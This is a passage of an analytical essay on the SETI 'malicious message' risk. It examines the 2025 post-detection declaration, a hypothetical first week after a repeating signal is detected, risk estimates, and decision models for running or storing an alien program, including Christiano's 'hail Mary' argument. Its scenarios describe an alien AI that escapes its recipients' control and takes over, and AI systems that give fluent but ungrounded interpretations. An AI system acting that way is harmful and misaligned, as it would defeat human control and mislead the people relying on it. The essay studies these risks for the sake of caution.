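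Article 4 calls for "safe, reliable, and resilient" handling of data, with copies stored in at least two repositories in different places and accessible to scientists. Garrett, who now chairs the Academy's SETI committee, told Cooper that the new protocols don't expressly address the risk of a harmful download, but that their archiving rules reduce it indirectly. That seems doubtful, because although two repositories protect a recording against fire, loss and tampering, they also make a dangerous message easier to obtain and harder to destroy.

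The phrase "precautionary protocols" in Article 5 looks like a more promising basis for a quarantine, because the declaration doesn't define it and a committee could include a quarantine among those protocols. But the sentence is about protecting the evidence, so the phrase probably refers to safeguards for the data rather than for the people reading it. The same article also calls for an international agreement to protect the signal's frequencies so that telescopes can keep receiving it, whereas Turchin's satellite would jam the signal to prevent reception.

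Under Article 7, nobody should reply until international consultations have taken place. This is the strictest rule in the document, but it doesn't cover running a received program, since that isn't a reply. Under Article 8, SETI researchers should work with legal authorities on "clear frameworks for managing the dissemination of information" about detections. Limits on publishing dangerous content might fit there, though the article also stresses transparency.

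The declaration does not require a quarantine or forbid anyone to run code from a message. It is also voluntary. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, explain that the drafters decided against asking organisations to sign it and made it the collective responsibility of the SETI community. Companies, intelligence agencies and hobbyists have not committed to following it.

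The absence of a quarantine rule doesn't show that the field considered and rejected one. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that more than 350 researchers and practitioners had been involved in the update, but Garrett and colleagues report that they invited over 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and 30 responded. Their account of the main changes covers verification, archiving, researchers' safety and replies, but not harmful content.

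### What has followed the declaration

*A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) says that the declaration's preamble anticipates further guidelines on best practice. Article 6 provides for a Post-Detection Sub-Committee of scientists, lawyers, ethicists and communication experts. In June 2026 the Academy said that its SETI committee would now move to set this up. The previous year, *Notes from the Chair* (Garrett, 2025) recorded that delays in agreeing new terms of reference had prevented the SETI committee from adding members, although the Academy expected to resolve this within a year.

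The first draft guidelines don't cover how to handle a message's content. In *Beyond the Beacon* (October 2026), Garrett mentions one draft on communicating science and risk to the public and another on the safety of researchers. The paper calls content handling one of the most pressing subjects still to cover and offers questions for the community to consider. Garrett accepts that machine-readable content could lead people to execute instructions they don't understand, but favours careful handling over leaving a message unread.

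There is also a case against planning in too much detail. In a talk summarised in *What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026), Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist who helped revise the declaration, warned that constant speculation about aliens affects how people would interpret a real discovery. Rules for a message like the one in *A for Andromeda* might encourage people to see a trap in a harmless archive. This objection applies less to a rule against running unknown code, because that rule makes sense whatever the senders are like.

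### Why secrecy is hard to combine with checking

A discoverer needs another observatory to confirm a signal and has to tell it where to point and which frequency to use. The second observatory can then record the message itself. Garrett concludes that in most realistic cases, the raw data, or the means of getting them, will be widely available before anyone understands what the signal contains. A detection might begin as a plain tone and turn out months later to have a faint, information-rich signal beside it, by which time a rule to keep the source secret would be useless.

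Leaks can shorten the private period further, as they did with the candidate signal from Proxima Centauri. According to an article in Smithsonian Magazine, scientists will tweet and blog as soon as an interesting signal appears, although checking it may take days.

How far the message spreads after that depends on its signal strength. Turchin points out that people with private dishes 1 to 3 metres across might be able to download a message if they knew its position and frequency. Carrigan's example is a megawatt transmitter 40 light-years away that sends 100 kilobits a second, which requires a receiving dish with an effective area of about 50,000 square metres. A 3-metre dish has an effective area of about 4 square metres, 12,000 times less, so its owner would have to combine 12,000 copies of a one-gigabyte message, which would take 30 years. To reach such dishes with a single copy, the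 sender would need about 12 gigawatts, roughly the output of a dozen large power stations.

Secrecy is therefore most practical for a faint signal, because only a few states could read it. For the same reason, a faint signal is the most likely to encourage rivalry between states. No state could monopolise a strong signal, but it would also be impossible to keep secret.

Garrett argues that large corporations have the computing power, the AI and in some cases the receivers to work on a signal by themselves, with no obligation to disclose what they find. Publishing the data would give everyone equal access to it, but the companies with the most computing power could still decode it first and keep the results to themselves.

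Wright and colleagues suggest the Antarctic Treaty as a model for openness that goes beyond publishing data. The treaty lets member countries send observers to inspect any station on the continent at any time. Similar inspections might reassure governments that nobody was hiding a signal. They could also help enforce a ban on running an alien program if the program needed a large data centre, which inspectors can find and visit, but they would achieve very little if it could run on a laptop.

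### The first week of a repeating signal

Suppose two observatories have just confirmed a signal that repeats a one-gigabyte message every 22 hours. It is strong enough to read with a 30-metre dish, and dozens of those exist. The first 10 megabytes, which take 13 minutes to arrive, are a primer with simple pictures. The other 99 per cent looks like random noise, and the last part of the primer seems to describe a program for unpacking it.

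Even recording the message would require cooperation. A telescope that could receive the signal for eight hours a day would need about ten days to record every part of the loop, because it would pick up mostly the same section on successive days. Three telescopes spread around the world could record the whole loop in about a day, and the recording would fit on the cheapest memory stick.

The project *A Sign in Space* gives some idea of how fast decoding might go. Artists and scientists transmitted a simulated alien message and released the recording to the public. According to Garrett, a community of thousands extracted the signal within days but needed another year to decode the image it contained, a diagram of amino acids. So by the end of the week, many people would probably have the bits and some understanding of the primer. They wouldn't know whether the rest was a photograph album,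 a program or an encrypted file, because well-compressed data looks much the same in each case.

| Procedure | What it would require in the first week | Where it would break down |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated computers | Moving all recordings to machines with no network connection | Observatories' networked computers would already have handled the data |
| Review before publication | Appointing reviewers and persuading every observatory to wait for them | The reviewers could read only the first 1 per cent |
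| Reading on paper | Printing the plain section, about 320 sheets with half-millimetre dots | The rest would fill 32,000 sheets with what looked like static |
| Destruction | Deleting every recording | A new copy would arrive every 22 hours |
| No running or building | Agreeing whether unpacking the data counts as running a program | A single group could ignore the agreement |
| Secrecy about the source | Limiting the position and frequency to a few trustees | Staff at two observatories would already know both |
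| Jamming | Having satellites in orbit that could transmit on the right frequency | Nobody could build and launch them in a week |
| Postponing SETI | Having stopped the search years earlier | Somebody has already found the signal |

The declaration's call for a prompt announcement would put pressure on the review, and each day of silence would give other governments more reason to suspect that the message contained something valuable. Meanwhile, people outside the review would be asking AI systems to interpret the message. Garrett warns that systems trained on human languages and pictures may produce fluent, coherent interpretations that have little to do with the signal. If somebody published an interpretation on the fifth day that promised a cure for cancer, the reviewers could say that they hadn't confirmed it, but they couldn't yet show that it was wrong.

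The ban on running and building would last longest because it doesn't depend on controlling the data. It is also compatible with every article of the declaration. The observatories could publish the recordings and the primer, as Articles 3 and 4 ask, while urging everyone not to run the unpacking program until several groups had studied its instructions. The Academy could put this in a guideline without amending the declaration. The ban would be at greatest risk once somebody posted a working emulator online.

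## Whether to read, run or destroy a message

Hippke and Learned say the recipients of a complex message can either destroy it or take the risk. People could also store it unread, or read the plain parts and run nothing. Much of the debate treats three decisions as one: whether to search for messages, whether to read one, and whether to run or build what it contains. Astronomers can stop searching at any time. People who have read a message can't forget it, but they can still choose what to do next, whereas starting a seed AI may leave them no further choice.

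### How likely the danger is

Very few writers have put a number on the risk. The 2022 online essay gives a 99 per cent probability that at least one objection makes it minimal. The main objections are that a civilization close enough to send messages should already be visible, and that its ships should arrive soon after its signals. If all the objections fail, the essay estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that SETI will directly cause human extinction in the next 1,000 years. Multiplying this by the 1 per cent chance that they all fail gives an overall risk of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

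The essay calls this estimate "highly non-robust", and it is sensitive to the probability assigned to each objection. If two independent objections each have a 90 per cent chance of being right, we can be 99 per cent confident that at least one is, which leaves a 1 per cent risk that both are wrong. If each has an 80 per cent chance, that risk rises to 4 per cent. The objections may not be independent either, since somebody who is wrong about what advanced technology looks like could also be wrong about how fast it travels.

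Turchin's draft says that nobody can estimate the probabilities numerically and then estimates 1 per cent. Apart from the existence of an alien AI at a suitable distance, it lists five conditions:

- The AI chooses to attack.
- The program is small enough to send.
- People find the signal before they have a powerful AI of their own.
- Somebody runs the program and loses control of it.
- Everybody dies.

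Turchin rates the second condition as likely, the fourth as very likely and the fifth as almost certain, so nearly all the doubt is about whether attackers exist and whether people find the signal in time, the parts with the least evidence. The published article gives no figure. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* ranks a malicious message far above invasion and METI, but a ranking doesn't show how large any of these risks is. Hippke and Learned call the risk very small but not zero, and suggest that a first message is much more likely to come from a friendly civilization.

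All of these estimates apply before a message has been found. If an alien program arrived tomorrow, the 2022 essay's 99 per cent confidence in safety would no longer be justified, because the main objections are reasons to doubt that such a message would ever come. The estimate of 10 to 20 per cent might also be too low, since it allows for the possibility that no message arrives in 1,000 years. People who consider SETI safe because such a message is unlikely cannot use that reason to argue that running one would be safe.

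### The sceptics' case

Most people who work on SETI dismiss the danger. Turchin reports that Shostak knows about it but doesn't regard it as serious. Shostak's reason, given in SC Media, is that radio searches average the signals they receive, but this protects people only until somebody records the signal without averaging it.

A better reason for doubt is the number of things that have to go right for the attacker. One reader of the 2022 essay guessed the odds for a sender who aims at Earth in particular:

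| What the sender has to do | Reader's guess |
|---|---|
| Write data that people's software can interpret | 1% |
| Make it fit the design of their computers | 10% |
| Get it to Earth without damage | 1% |
| Find enough computing power when it arrives | 1% |
| Fit a working AI into the transmission | 100% |
| Get past people who notice the danger | 10% |

These probabilities multiply to 1 in 100 million, which is about a million times higher than the reader's own conclusion of trillionths of a per cent. For a sender who doesn't know about Earth, the reader gave several of the steps no chance.

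But the first two steps are obstacles to an exploit, like the ones Leech calculated. A message that teaches its own language and describes its own computer avoids them, which raises the odds to 1 in 100,000. If the sender also repeats the message so that recipients can correct errors, the third step becomes easy and the odds rise to 1 in 1,000. These guesses are no better founded than the essay's, and the answer changes by a factor of 100,000 depending on which attack the reader has in mind.

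Sceptics can also argue that people are unsuitable targets, because a distant sender can't know that they exist and the solar system has little that other systems lack. This is a good reason to doubt that anybody has aimed an attack at Earth, but a weaker reason to doubt that anybody has broadcast one, since a broadcast takes the same resources however many civilizations receive it.

Another objection is that arguments from tiny chances of enormous outcomes can be used to justify listening, not listening or transmitting, so they can't help us choose between them. Suppose there is a one in a trillion chance that a message destroys humanity, and that this would prevent 10 million billion future lives. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, which seems a good reason to switch off the telescopes. But someone else can suppose a one in a trillion chance that a message saves humanity, and have an equally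 good reason to build more of them. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth handing over a wallet. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* uses much the same reasoning to defend a transmission that will almost certainly help nobody.

This objection works against a probability of one in a trillion but not against 0.1 per cent, which is not tiny. No airline would let a plane take off with a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing. A sceptic has to argue instead that nobody has good grounds for the 0.1 per cent, which is true of both figures.

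### Whether to search, and whether to read

According to Turchin, the astronomer Alan Penny accepts that listening may be dangerous but argues that there is no reason not to listen, because nobody can determine the probability of harm. But nobody can determine the probability of a benefit either, so the same argument would leave no reason to listen. People can take easy precautions against a danger without knowing its probability, and often do.

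One possible precaution is to postpone the search. In *X-risks of SETI and METI?*, one contributor tentatively favours waiting but admits that the case is subtler for SETI than for METI. If there is a permanent beacon, people would lose fairly little by waiting, because a beacon that has been running for a million years will probably still be there in 30 years. But the delay would achieve fairly little, since other astronomers could still find the beacon. Meanwhile, people would miss what a search could tell them about their own prospects. For example, the remains of many dead civilizations would be a warning, and a very old living one would show that survival is possible.

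In January 2026, Cooper reported Garrett's view that the concern is legitimate. Cooper adds that it needn't override everything else, and concludes that people potentially have much more to gain from SETI than to lose. This seems right for the search itself, which can end in a bare tone or in a message that people store and never run. Most of the danger therefore lies in later decisions that the search doesn't require anyone to make.

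The case for reading is also fairly strong. Sagan often described an "Encyclopaedia Galactica", which would hold everything a civilization knew and perhaps describe the technologies and cultures of many worlds. Even a few pages would answer questions that no experiment on Earth can, such as whether life elsewhere uses the same chemistry. People could learn a lot of this from plain text and pictures, which can still contain dangerous knowledge but can't act on their own.

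Hippke and Learned also "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message, because they think the possible benefits, such as those of joining a galactic network, are very large. But they believe that reading a complex message would mean running code from it, so their advice covers running code as well as reading text. Somebody could accept that advice for an encyclopedia but reject it for an AI that offers to answer questions about the encyclopedia.

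The one advantage of destroying a message instead of storing it is that nobody can later decide to read or run it. This is also the main disadvantage, because in 50 years people might be able to prove things about the program that they can't prove now, or might badly need what it offers. Destruction makes sense for somebody who has the only copy of a signal that will not repeat and who trusts future people less than present ones.

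### When running the program would improve the odds

Turchin describes a situation in which running an alien AI would be reasonable. Suppose that humanity's own chance of survival is *s*, and that the program is friendly with probability *f*. A friendly program saves everybody, and an unfriendly one kills everybody. People who never run it survive with probability *s*, and people who run it survive with probability *f*, so running it helps only if

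*f* > *s*.

In Turchin's example, 99 per cent of civilizations at our stage die out, so *s* is 1 per cent, and *f* is 50 per cent. Running the program raises the chance of survival from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. If *s* were 90 per cent, running it would lower the chance of survival to 50 per cent.

The value of *f* is very hard to justify. Turchin's argument about replication included a case where ten million healthy civilizations together send as many signals as one converted civilization. If every healthy civilization sent a friendly AI, *f* would be 50 per cent, as in the example. With 100 converted civilizations instead of one, *f* would be just under 1 per cent, and it would be slightly better not to run the program. *f* would be lower still if most healthy civilizations sent pictures or music, because then most of the programs would be hostile. Recipients can't determine *f* from the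 contents of the message, because a hostile sender would also claim to be a rescuer.

Turchin argues in a draft that receiving such a message is itself a reason to run it. The attack works best in a universe where most civilizations die out young, so the message suggests that *s* is low. But it also suggests that there are attackers, which lowers *f*. Without knowing which falls further, people can't tell whether the message has strengthened the case for running it.

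The comparison also leaves out waiting. Suppose that people could find out for certain whether the program was friendly, but that there was a probability *d* of their dying out before they finished. They would then survive with probability (1 − *d*) × *f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*, so waiting would be better than running the program at once if

(1 − *f*) × *s* > *d* × *f*.

When *f* is 50 per cent, *s* must therefore be greater than *d*. If *s* is 1 per cent and the danger is spread evenly over a century, people have a 4.5 per cent chance of dying out each year and should study the program for no more than about 80 days. If *s* is 50 per cent, they could study it for most of the century. People with a lower chance of survival lose less by being wrong about the program, so they should spend less time studying it.

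They could also keep the program and run it only if they faced a fatal disaster. If it was hostile, they would lose almost nothing, because they were about to die anyway. If they have a 50 per cent chance of seeing the disaster coming in time to run the program, their chance of survival is *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.5 × *f*.

| *s* | *f* | Never run it | Run it at once | Run it only as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
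| 1% | 50% | 1% | 50% | 26% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 92.5% |

Keeping the program in reserve is always better than never running it, even when *f* is lower than *s*. Running it at once is sometimes better than keeping it in reserve, depending on both numbers. When *f* is 50 per cent, for example, running it at once is better if *s* is below about 33 per cent. These comparisons ignore the risk that somebody runs the stored copy too early, which could easily be larger than the 2.5-percentage-point gain in the last row.

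Other things matter besides survival. If a friendly program kept people alive in a future worth half as much as the one they would have made themselves, *f* would have to be more than twice *s*. An unfriendly program might also attack other civilizations, and the formula doesn't include that loss.

People will disagree about *s* as well as *f*. Someone who thinks humanity has a 1 per cent chance of survival would run a program they trusted only 2 per cent, while someone who thinks it has an even chance would not. If thousands of people had copies, the most pessimistic would be the most likely to run the program, and they might be wrong about humanity's chances rather than about the program.

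Cooper asks why anyone should worry about a hypothetical alien AI when human-built AI is a much more immediate risk. Comparing the risks this way is sensible for deciding what to work on first. In Turchin's calculation, though, the danger from human-built AI lowers *s*, which makes it a reason to run the alien AI.

### An AI that was friendly to somebody else

Paul Christiano thinks that if people are likely to build an AI that doesn't share their values, an alien message could be a "hail Mary", a last resort with a small chance of success. The senders may also have built an AI that doesn't share their values, in which case the outcome would be bad. But if their AI does what they wanted, Christiano thinks people should be happy for it to take over the Earth, because "from behind the veil of ignorance we might have been in their place".

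The veil of ignorance is a device from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would have. Suppose there are two civilizations, each with one region of space and a 50 per cent chance of building an AI that shares its own values. If neither accepts the other's AI, each can expect its values to govern half a region on average. If both agree that whichever fails will let in the other's AI, each also gets the other's region whenever it succeeds and the other fails, which happens 25 per cent of the time. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.75 regions for both, so both would choose this rule before knowing how their own attempt would turn out.

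Christiano's argument differs from Turchin's because Turchin's friendly program saves people, while Christiano's might do nothing for them. It would carry out its makers' wishes, and people would accept it for the sake of fairness or because they thought the makers' future was worth having. They would also have to run it before they knew that their own AI had failed, giving up their own chance of success. Christiano therefore sees a benefit mainly if humanity's prospects with AI look worse than average.

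Humanity can't sign an agreement with a civilization that may have died out a million years ago, but Christiano thinks the rule might still make sense because of acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each cooperate because they expect the other to reason the same way. One reader of a later article applied the same idea to sending. If people committed never to transmit a hostile program, that would be evidence that other civilizations in the same position had done so too, and *f* would be a little higher. But the civilizations that made no such commitment would presumably send the most.

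Cooperation of this kind needs some way to exclude cheats. In a thought experiment about handing control to a simulated alien civilization, Christiano suggests first testing whether that civilization would do the same for others. The recipients of a message can't test its senders, so a civilization that would never accept anyone else's AI could still send out its own and benefit.

Christiano is also unsure how good such a future would be. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what people want. He roughly guesses that an AI pursuing its own ends could recover about a quarter of the value that people would lose by failing to build the right one, but says more thought could move this estimate to zero or above 90 per cent. If an alien AI with its own goals can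 produce something of value, so can a misaligned AI built on Earth, which makes it less urgent to run the alien one. Christiano would still much prefer people to build an AI that leaves them free to keep thinking about what they want.

Wei Dai, who proposed one of the decision theories behind this kind of reasoning, remained sceptical of the argument for accepting an alien AI. One reader asked Christiano whether the argument might count the same intuition twice. People may care about aliens for their own sake and also think a generous policy toward them is wise. If both come from the intuition about treating others as one would like to be treated, counting them separately would make people too generous. Christiano replied that the intuition comes before any clear division between values and strategy, and that he might endorse some of the double counting.

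*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* restates Christiano's argument and concludes that listening has a positive expected value for people who expect to build a hostile AI themselves. It assumes that a hostile alien AI would leave them no worse off, because they are doomed anyway. But some ways of losing control may be worse than others. An AI indifferent to suffering might create a great deal of it. If the alien program were more likely to do so than the one built on Earth, running it could make things worse even if people were certain to build a hostile AI themselves.
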